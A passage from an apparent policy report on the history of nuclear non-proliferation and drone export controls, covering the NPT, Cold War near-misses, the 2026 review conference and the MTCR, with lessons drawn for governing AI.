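A few days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have disarmed. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that this meant the plan had failed.

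Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to reach an agreement "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Any sequence of steps would have given one side an early advantage. Monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have seemed extremely dangerous to Moscow, because it would have shown a hostile power where everything was. Neither government wanted an agreement very much, either. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

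The two sides also spent a lot of time on the veto, which hardly mattered. The only serious sanction for breaking the agreement was war, and the other countries could have acted without the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. This is one case, and they admit that the Soviet evidence is thin, but Gromyko himself believed four decades later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

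Hatz describes a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, that compares this failure with the later success of the NPT. In their account, Moscow rejected Baruch's plan because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and the NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

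That inference needs a qualification, because the NPT also preserved an existing lead. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who thought the arms agreements of the period served the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power". Unlike in 1946, both superpowers were now among the states with the advantage. An unequal agreement on AI might therefore last if it favoured all the strongest rivals and gave the others something they wanted.

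### The bargain in the NPT

Serious negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in Geneva in 1965. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. That promise binds every member.

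The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 signatories, according to Asterisk. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Many states accepted such an unequal deal partly because it also bound their neighbours. A government that would rather not have the bomb, but fears a rival getting one, gains a lot from a rule that binds both. Regional treaties work in the same way. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region. The superpowers also put pressure on their own allies. Asterisk cites the historian Jonathan Hunt's finding that separate bargains inside the alliances restrained several regional powers.

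The treaty was weak at first, and Asterisk compares it to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had active weapons programmes, also declined to join. Röhrlich notes that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Much of the regime's strength came later, when governments tightened export rules after India's test and inspections after the discoveries in Iraq.

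### Measuring the treaty's effect

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only North Korea has ever left the treaty and that no state has managed to make nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a state that wants a bomb can stay out of the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did.

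It is hard to measure how well the nonproliferation treaty works because some of its members never wanted nuclear weapons. Ireland campaigned for a treaty and had no interest in a bomb, so its compliance is not evidence either way. Another government might want a bomb but sign under pressure from an ally, then find that inspections make it too risky to go ahead. The treaty would then have made a difference. A third might sign under one leader and regret it under the next. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that researchers cannot tell these governments apart, since all of them have good reason to claim they never wanted the weapon.

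Researchers can't randomly assign states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they use statistics to study its effect. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 statistical studies. Membership was associated with less proliferation in six of them, and the other seven had mixed results or showed no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for selection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their data consist of country-years, so Sweden in 1970 and Sweden in 1971 are separate observations. They used a country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT in a given year. They matched country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside it, then ran a regression on the matched sample to compare how often states pursued nuclear weapons.

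A state outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in any one year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member, so membership cut the risk by more than four fifths. If the risk were the same and independent every year, about 75 per cent of states outside the treaty would pursue a bomb within twenty years, compared with about 20 per cent of members.

These percentages make sense only for states that have the means to build a bomb and face serious threats. If each of the roughly 180 members without nuclear weapons had a 1.14 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, there would be about two new programmes annually, far more than there have been.

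The matching corrects for selection only as far as the researchers can measure what made governments sign. The most important factor, a secret wish for a bomb, is also the hardest to observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large the effect of an unmeasured factor would have to be to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. CSIS still thinks it may be impossible to settle the question with statistics. There are also so few weapons programmes that a historian who redates two or three can change the findings.

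The treaty probably reduced proliferation, given this result and what is known about individual cases. But the size of the effect is much less certain than the two percentages suggest.

### Sanctions, alliances and other explanations

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, gives more of the credit to American threats. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he notes that sanctions have a poor record against programmes that are already running, and argues that this is what we should expect if the threat of sanctions works. Leaders whose countries depend on American trade and protection see the danger and never start a programme. The only governments that go ahead are isolated ones with little to lose, so the sanctions the United States then imposes have little effect. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore leaves out the cases where the threat was enough.

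The threat of American sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made them mandatory. Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both faced serious security threats and had started work on a bomb, but they gave way when the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Reviewers of Miller's later book found the sanctions argument convincing in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

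Miller's account has a selection problem of its own, though. Countries that depend heavily on the United States often have American protection too, so they have less need for a bomb as well as more fear of losing aid. The NPT also gained many members in the same years that the sanctions laws came in, so the timing fits Miller's account but could also mean that the treaty was responsible for much of the restraint.

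A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, treats nuclear proliferation as reversible. It finds that the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting a weapons programme but makes states that already have a programme less likely to give it up. This is roughly what one would expect from Miller's argument, because a government that starts despite the penalties is probably determined. The study also finds that latency makes a state more likely to pursue a bomb and more likely to reverse course, since it can easily restart if it changes its mind.

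Much evidence from individual cases suggests that alliance guarantees discourage states from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb and faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but they relied on American protection. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. When the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw a division from South Korea, President Park Chung-hee began seeking a bomb. The effect of a guarantee is hard to separate from the effect of the threat of losing it, because an ally that builds its own bomb risks losing the protection that made one unnecessary.

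Technical difficulty helps explain why nuclear weapons take so long to build, but it is a weaker explanation for why most states don't build them. Making fissile material takes years and large plants, which gives other governments time to notice and object. However, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons while they were poor, and much richer countries that could have done so more easily chose not to. Difficulty probably did stop some badly run programmes, such as Libya's.

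For most countries, the best explanation is that their governments did not want nuclear weapons much. A bomb is expensive, alarms neighbouring countries and is useless for most of what armies do. New Zealand and Costa Rica, for example, would have gone without one even if there had been no Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence on whether controls worked comes from the roughly thirty states that considered a bomb, and in those cases pressure from allies and the treaty both seem to have mattered.

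Asterisk suggests that the belief that respectable states do without nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, export controls or threats of force. This norm grew along with the taboo on using the weapons, which began when people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its effect is harder to test than that of the other measures, because a government that gives up the bomb under American pressure may well say it acted on principle, and after a generation its citizens may believe it. The norm is probably real by now in countries such as Sweden, but it has done little to restrain states that feel seriously threatened and have no protector, such as Pakistan.

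These causes also supported one another. Inspections gave governments evidence of cheating, and the treaty gave them a legal reason to punish it. Alliance guarantees made the treaty easier to sign. It would be a mistake to expect a similar treaty for another technology to achieve the same result without the other causes.

Of the reasons so few states have nuclear weapons, lack of interest is the hardest to reproduce for AGI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, so its civilian economy loses very little. But governments and companies want more capable AI for civilian uses, and the researchers most afraid of it worry about civilian systems as well as military ones. Asterisk nevertheless argues that norms of caution could develop, and notes that the heads of several AI companies have expressed concerns about safety. However, the nuclear taboo developed after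 the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no comparable event so far.

### Keeping the weapons from being used

All of this concerns who gets nuclear weapons and has little bearing on whether the owners will use them. The NPT also sets no limit on how many they may have. The superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. By the end of the Cold War the total was about 57,000, by Asterisk's count. The worst known accidents and false alarms happened in the United States and the Soviet Union, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons.

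On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to detonate. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. The bomb was well over a hundred times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain thought that war might have begun. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts are less dramatic, and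 historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have been just as sceptical, but relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn and they would have had only minutes to decide.

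People draw opposite conclusions from such incidents. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because even a small chance of retaliation is too much to risk. On this view, the important fact about the Cuban crisis is that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both looked hard for a way out. Scott Sagan, who studied American military records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found many more dangerous accidents than he had expected and thought that large organisations could not reliably prevent them. McNamara, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, said in old age that luck had prevented nuclear war.

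Control of nuclear weapons also arguably improved. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963. American engineers added coded locks to many weapons and developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. In 1968, after another crash, the US Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, the practice that had led to the Goldsboro accident.

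Deterrence explains well why leaders avoided deliberate attacks. It explains much less about Goldsboro, which was an accident, or B-59, whose captain could not reach the leaders whom deterrence was supposed to restrain. A fair amount of luck seems to be the best explanation for those. The two superpowers had good reasons to avoid war and improved their safeguards over time, but in the early decades they also ran risks that neither understood.

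The number of nuclear states still matters for this risk, because each new one has to learn to handle the weapons safely and adds more possible pairs of rivals. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and 25 would make 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but some would be neighbours with little time to check whether a warning of attack is real.

### Arms control in 2026

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and closed on 22 May without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts and decided not to put the last one up for adoption.

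The final dispute was over a passage faulting Iran, which the American delegation insisted on including, diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran rejected the passage and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts some of the blame on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which resisted any serious discussion of disarmament.

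The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages about its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine. The treaty remains in force, and its members' legal obligations haven't changed. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) calls the abandoned document "very modest" and finds that members still praise the treaty but do little to carry it out. Three failures in a row make it harder for the nuclear-weapon states to claim that they are keeping their side of the bargain.

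Limits on the largest arsenals have also lapsed. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he would seek a broader agreement that included China, which is expanding its arsenal quickly. American officials have accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

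No replacement was in place by September. That month, Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) said the United States, China and Russia were seeking to enlarge their deployed strategic arsenals and field "more usable" tactical weapons. The two largest nuclear powers had accepted some kind of negotiated limit for most of the previous half century.

Some American allies have begun to talk about alternatives to American protection. The Loop's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty in a fracturing global landscape* cites French president Emmanuel Macron's proposal to extend France's nuclear deterrent to its European allies, and Polish prime minister Donald Tusk's suggestion that Poland consider its own nuclear weapons. According to the article, such moves could be close to fatal for the NPT. *One Year In* describes the interest that several allies showed in March 2025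 as open defiance of the treaty. That is too strong, because the NPT forbids members to acquire nuclear weapons but does not forbid their leaders to discuss them. A French promise to defend Poland would not break the treaty either, as long as France kept control of the bombs.

South Korea had a similar debate earlier. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said the country might build its own bomb if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea repeated its commitment to the NPT. The American security guarantee still worked that time, but it depends on the ally believing that an American president would keep it.

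If that belief disappeared, technical difficulty would not be much of an obstacle for the richest allies. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over a thousand times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. It could leave the NPT with three months' notice. Japan's restraint depends mainly on its alliance with the United States and strong public opposition to nuclear weapons.

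## How export controls on military drones worked and where they failed

Many governments wanted armed drones, though most had never much wanted nuclear weapons. No treaty limits who may own armed drones. The main international control, the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), affects only what its members sell. Its record helps show how much refusing to sell can achieve when demand is strong.

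The G7 industrial democracies set up the MTCR, which now has 35 member countries. It has no inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members agree on common guidelines, apply them through their own laws and tell one another which exports they have refused.

The guidelines put goods into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Governments should treat a request for any of these with "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer wants it for, and approve it only on rare occasions. They may not export the factories that make these systems. Category II contains components, dual-use goods, and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Members decide on Category II exports case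 by case.

Members also have a "no undercut" policy, which CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes. If one member refuses to export an item, the others agree to refuse it too, so that their companies don't profit from the refusal. The policy doesn't bind sellers outside the group.

### A missile rule that came to cover drones

A Pentagon working group set the payload and range limits in June 1983, according to a history of the negotiations by Richard Speier that CSIS quotes. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A commander there would want to keep launchers well behind the front and still reach targets well beyond it, which took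 about 300 km. The limits therefore separate vehicles that could deliver a crude atomic bomb from those that could not, and were not designed with conventional weapons in mind.

The rule covered drones because, in the 1980s, they resembled missiles more than aircraft. Most drones then flew one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles, or very short surveillance flights, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020, republished by Al Majalla). A modern military drone can stay up for a day or more and then land, but it remained in the missile category.

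The MTCR exempts aircraft with a pilot on board, so it does not restrict sales of the F-16 fighter, which can carry several tonnes of bombs, including nuclear ones. Yet it places the MQ-9 Reaper, a much slower drone that lifts about 1,700 kg and flies about 1,850 km, in Category I.

A sharp limit also lets manufacturers design drones to fall just below it. China says that the drones it exports fall just below Category I, and its Wing Loong II has an advertised weapons load of 480 kg. The regime counts what an aircraft could carry if its owner traded fuel for weapons, so the classification of designs this close to the limit is debatable. A 500 kg payload matters much more for delivering a primitive nuclear warhead than for destroying a tank. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, which is plenty for the small guided bombs it drops, since they weigh around 22 kg each.

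### What happened when the United States held back

Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Horowitz and colleagues count 18 more countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, according to an article in Al Majalla, while the United States exported armed drones only to France.

Several American partners asked Washington for drones before buying them from China. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, report that repeated refusals led many Middle Eastern governments to seek other suppliers, and that China sold drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq. Some of these governments later worked with China on manufacturing.

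China also imposed fewer conditions on buyers than the United States did. Under a 2015 policy, the United States required buyers to follow international law and not to use military drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. It could also stop supplying spare parts and ammunition to a government that broke the rules. A retired Chinese general described China's looser terms as one of its main advantages in selling arms.

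The statistical evidence for China's effect comes from *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022). The researchers compiled a dataset of the countries that sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, then tested which characteristics predicted this. Security threats such as terrorism mattered, and governments that sought international status were more likely to pursue the weapons. Being a democracy made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and to obtain armed drones. The 2020 article puts the gap in the later period at more than eight to one.

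They attribute the pattern to a supply shock. Many governments of all kinds had wanted armed drones, and when China began exporting them, those that gained access were mainly the ones Washington would not supply. The sales fit this explanation well, because nine of the eleven countries that bought from China were non-democracies at the time.

The figure of eight is less certain than the direction of the change. It is based on only 18 new owners, so reclassifying two or three of them would alter it noticeably. Wars in Libya, Syria, Iraq and Yemen after 2011 also gave many authoritarian governments in the region new reasons to want drones, and a statistical control for security threats may not fully account for that. *Droning On* (2017), an earlier study by two of the three scholars, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop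 armed drone programmes. Both results can be true, but they show how much the answer depends on the years covered and on how one classifies governments.

China soon lost its lead. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. It covers armed and unarmed drones of every size and includes gifts and leases. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. Six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six bought Turkey's TB2. Buyers had seen it perform well in Libya, in Ukraine and in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia, and Turkey delivered quickly. Transfers to Africa rose from one or two a year before 2020 to about 13 a year afterwards.

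CNAS also counts 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of them (about 45 sales), China 26 per cent (about 18) and the United States 8 per cent (about 6). These shares leave out Israel and Iran, and a sale of two aircraft counts the same as a sale of fifty.

| Supplier | Relation to the MTCR | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Founding member | Few armed drones, mostly to close allies |
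| Turkey | Member | TB2s to dozens of countries |
| Israel | Not a member, follows the rules informally | With the United States, dominated the early market |
| China | Not a member, promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines | Armed drones, mainly to non-democracies |
| Iran | Outside the regime | One-way attack drones to Russia, Tajikistan and armed groups |

Drones spread partly because of how the regime's rules were designed, and not only because of the countries outside it, which American officials usually blame. Turkey has been a member for decades, according to World of Aviation, and it became the largest seller without having to break the rules, because the TB2's payload is far below the Category I threshold. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists Israel among the states that adhere to the regime less formally. Even if every country had been a full member, the TB2 would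 still have been in Category II, where each government decides for itself whether to approve exports.

Iran is the clearest example of a drone exporter outside the MTCR. Its Shahed drones are loitering munitions, which fly to a target and explode on it, and it has supplied such weapons to Hezbollah, the Houthis and Russia. The Shahed-136 can fly well over 1,000 km, but its warhead weighs only around 50 kg, so the presumption of denial would not apply even if Iran were a member. Russia, which now assembles Shaheds itself, is a member, but the regime restricts members' exports, not their purchases.

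### How the United States loosened the rule

American officials first tried to change the MTCR guidelines by agreement. They presented a paper to the other members in 2017, and in March 2018 they proposed moving drones slower than 800 km/h into Category II. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, reports in an official paper, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), that Washington argued its case at five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries and revised the proposal several times. The MTCR works by consensus, so a single member can block any change. Ford complained, without naming a country, that "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could do so. Russia is the obvious candidate, and it chaired the regime from October 2021 (Murphy, 2021).

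On 24 July 2020 the United States stopped waiting and announced that it would treat most drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. The change covered the Reaper, whose top speed is under 500 km/h, but not cruise missiles or fast combat drones. Ford's legal argument was that a presumption of denial is not a ban. Courts presume that defendants are innocent but convict some of them when the evidence is good enough, and a government may likewise decide that some drones overcome the presumption.

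Ford defended the policy by arguing that slow drones are poorly suited to delivering nuclear weapons, and that refusing to sell them left the market to the least responsible suppliers. If drones were going to spread anyway, Ford argued, it was better for buyers to get them from a seller that monitored their use. Ford still wanted strict rules for missiles, and believed that a regime might break down if it could not adapt.

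Opponents thought the change would damage the regime more than it helped American companies. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports the concern that other states would reinterpret the guidelines to suit themselves, since compliance is voluntary. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, predicted that the change would not help American firms win markets that China and Israel already dominated, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I did not cover. Senator Bob Menendez objected that the change would give deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both bombed civilians in Yemen, stood to benefit. Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to go ahead.

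Stohl's commercial prediction was fairly accurate for the first few years. The Trump administration told Congress that it had approved sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, but CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after the policy change. CSIS blames the policy's implementation, since the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance and added delays and conditions. The Biden administration kept the policy.

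In January 2025, in his last weeks in office, Biden issued a memorandum that went further in scope, covering missiles and space rockets as well as drones. It gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to partners with strong export controls, but kept the ban on exporting complete factories. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) gives the reasons as stronger allies, a healthier defence industry and closer cooperation with Britain and Australia.

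Vann Van Diepen, a former senior nonproliferation official, thought the memorandum would backfire. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, he objects that a government that stretches its own discretion to help its friends will struggle to stop others doing the same for theirs. Russia or China could describe missile technology as space technology and sell it to an American adversary. Van Diepen also expected that supporting foreign missile programmes through exports would create competitors for American firms. This concern differs from the one about lost sales, and helping an ally build its own missiles does seem more likely to create a rival than selling it finished aircraft.

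The largest change for drones came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews those for fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, describe this as a way to sidestep the MTCR. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an unnamed official who told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Buyers still need approval under the general American policy on arms sales, which takes nonproliferation into account.

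Treating drones as aircraft removes the odd difference between the rules for drones and those for the F-16. Dent and Rumley welcomed the change as overdue, but wanted clear principles on who may buy what and strict safeguards against a rival obtaining the technology. The Congressional Research Service cites an older warning from Van Diepen that if members may exempt drones because armies now use them in ordinary wars, someone can make the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic missiles. CSIS does make that argument, as a reason to loosen the rules further. It would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, for missiles as well as drones.

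American sales have grown, but it is hard to say how much the latest change contributed. Washington approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to Qatar in March 2025, six months before the announcement. Breaking Defense (2025) called it the first sale of these drones to the Middle East. Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, was still negotiating a package of up to 130 in November 2025, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia for up to 130 MQ-9B drones*. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* values the MQ-9B deals already signed at $12 billion. In July 2026 GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics division that makes the aircraft, said that nearly a dozen nations operated it or had ordered it. It named five: Britain, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland. All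 are NATO allies that would have been unlikely to buy from China.

None of the three American changes altered the MTCR's guidelines, which members can amend only by consensus. The fear that other governments would copy the American approach is hard to test with drones, because China and Turkey were already selling large numbers of them before the first change.

### What the regime achieved

The MTCR worked better for missiles than for drones. CSIS credits the controls with raising the cost of missile programmes, slowing them and in a few cases helping to end them. It names Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. This praise is more persuasive because CSIS wants to discard much of the regime. The 500 kg and 300 km limits also became an informal international standard. In *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion published by CSIS, Tom Karako, who heads its missile defence project, said the limits were the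 basis for deciding in 2004 which missiles Libya could keep.

Conditions in 1987 favoured export controls. Of the complete ballistic missiles above the threshold, only the Soviet Scud had spread widely. Western countries led in the technology, and large missiles needed engines, guidance systems and materials that few firms could supply. A ballistic missile programme was also a strong sign that a government wanted nuclear weapons, so members had a serious reason to give up the sales.

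The regime probably doesn't deserve full credit. South Africa and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions in the same period, for reasons that had little to do with export rules, and long-range missiles were less useful to them without nuclear warheads. The controls also failed to stop determined outsiders. Ford notes that the worst missile proliferation came from North Korea, Iran and Chinese entities. North Korea and Iran had been targets of the controls, and both have since supplied weapons to Russia.

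Export controls may have slowed the spread of armed drones somewhat. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001, and ten years later only two other countries had armed drones. This was partly because the United States limited its exports and partly because few countries could make a good military drone. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated kinds. The delay ended once China began exporting, which suggests that it had depended on a shortage of sellers.

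The clearest effect of refusing to export military drones was to change who supplied them. Refusals may also have kept the heaviest drones, classed as Category I, rare, but these are expensive and many buyers would have chosen something smaller anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had exported Category I drones only to France, Italy, Germany and Britain. Outside reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as other exporters, though the Emirati government denies it.

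The original purpose of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was to stop the delivery of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it has not obviously failed at that. Studies by the RAND Corporation in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that drones would spread the ability to deliver such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether any country is trying to turn drones into cruise missiles. The MTCR did fail to keep armed drones scarce. American officials used it for that for years, although it was never really its purpose.

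CSIS makes the stronger claim that refusing to export drones was self-defeating because it spurred drone industries in Turkey, South Korea, Israel and China. That is plausible for some of them. But Israel was already selling drones to the US Navy in the 1980s, and China was building them for its own forces. Turkey relied on its own industry after members of Congress held up its request for armed American drones, largely because of its foreign policy. CSIS also says that MTCR restrictions explain why Ukraine was flying Turkish drones and not American ones when Russia invaded in 2022. Kuramitsu cites a different reason Washington was reluctant to provide Kyiv with large drones. It worried that Russia might capture the technology, and lifting the MTCR restrictions would not have changed that.

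### When other suppliers can fill the gap

Refusing to sell works best when the countries that refuse control most of the supply and buyers cannot accept a slightly less capable alternative. The MTCR's members came fairly close to meeting these conditions for ballistic missiles in 1987, but not for drones. Manufacturers could build drones by combining commercial engines, cameras and satellite navigation, and a much smaller aircraft was enough for the buyer's purpose. Small commercial drones later made control even harder.

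Refusing to export drones can also weaken support for export controls. Each refused customer gives a rival seller revenue and experience, which help it improve its next product. Domestic companies lose orders and lobby for looser rules, and the government finds it harder to rebut their arguments as more alternative suppliers appear. The American rule changes of 2020 and 2025 followed this pattern. Refusal can still be worthwhile if a government doesn't want its weapons used in a particular war. Menendez objected for this reason, and the availability of Chinese drones doesn't answer his objection. Even then, refusal does more to keep the seller from being complicit than to protect people from drone attacks.

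Ford also saw a problem with rules that rely on fixed technical limits. The figures chosen in 1983 described a real danger at the time, but the consensus rule then made them almost impossible to revise. Ford said this was why American diplomats working on rules for cyberspace tried to define bad behaviour by its effects. Regulators who set a fixed threshold for AI, such as an amount of compute, could face the same problem within a few years, because AI changes faster than aircraft do.

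Turkey has overtaken China in military drone sales, but China can still restrict the spread of drones because manufacturers abroad use Chinese parts. On 18 November 2026 China began requiring export licences for certain drones and for engines and autopilots designed for them. In Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), the commerce ministry cites national security and nonproliferation duties. Three months earlier the United States had eased its rules on drones that fly for less than three hours, according to Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026).

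China's new export licensing rules cover some of the engines in the Shaheds that Russia builds. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Russia gets nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology restricted by Western sanctions through China. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked Beijing and asked it to enforce the rules strictly, but said some critical parts were still not on the list. The Chinese ministry has said it will approve licence applications that meet its requirements.

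## Why states accepted inspection of nuclear plants but not limits on drones

Foreign inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants all over the world, but no treaty has them inspect drone factories. Part of the reason is that far more governments wanted armed drones than nuclear weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, argues that the technologies themselves matter too. An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspections become a way of spying. Meeting both conditions is much harder for some technologies than for others.

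### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability determines how closely an inspector has to look. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether companies develop it differently, whether its owners deploy it differently, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship has heavy armour and very large guns, and nobody can quickly turn a cargo ship into one. Governments could therefore check each other's fleets with their own intelligence services, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors.

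The more widely a technology is integrated into a state's military and industry, the more an inspector could learn beyond what the inspection is meant to check. A cheap technology with many uses tends to be found near other military and commercial secrets, which an inspection could expose.

Combining the two gives four cells. The counts refer to the historical episodes that Vaynman and Volpe examined.

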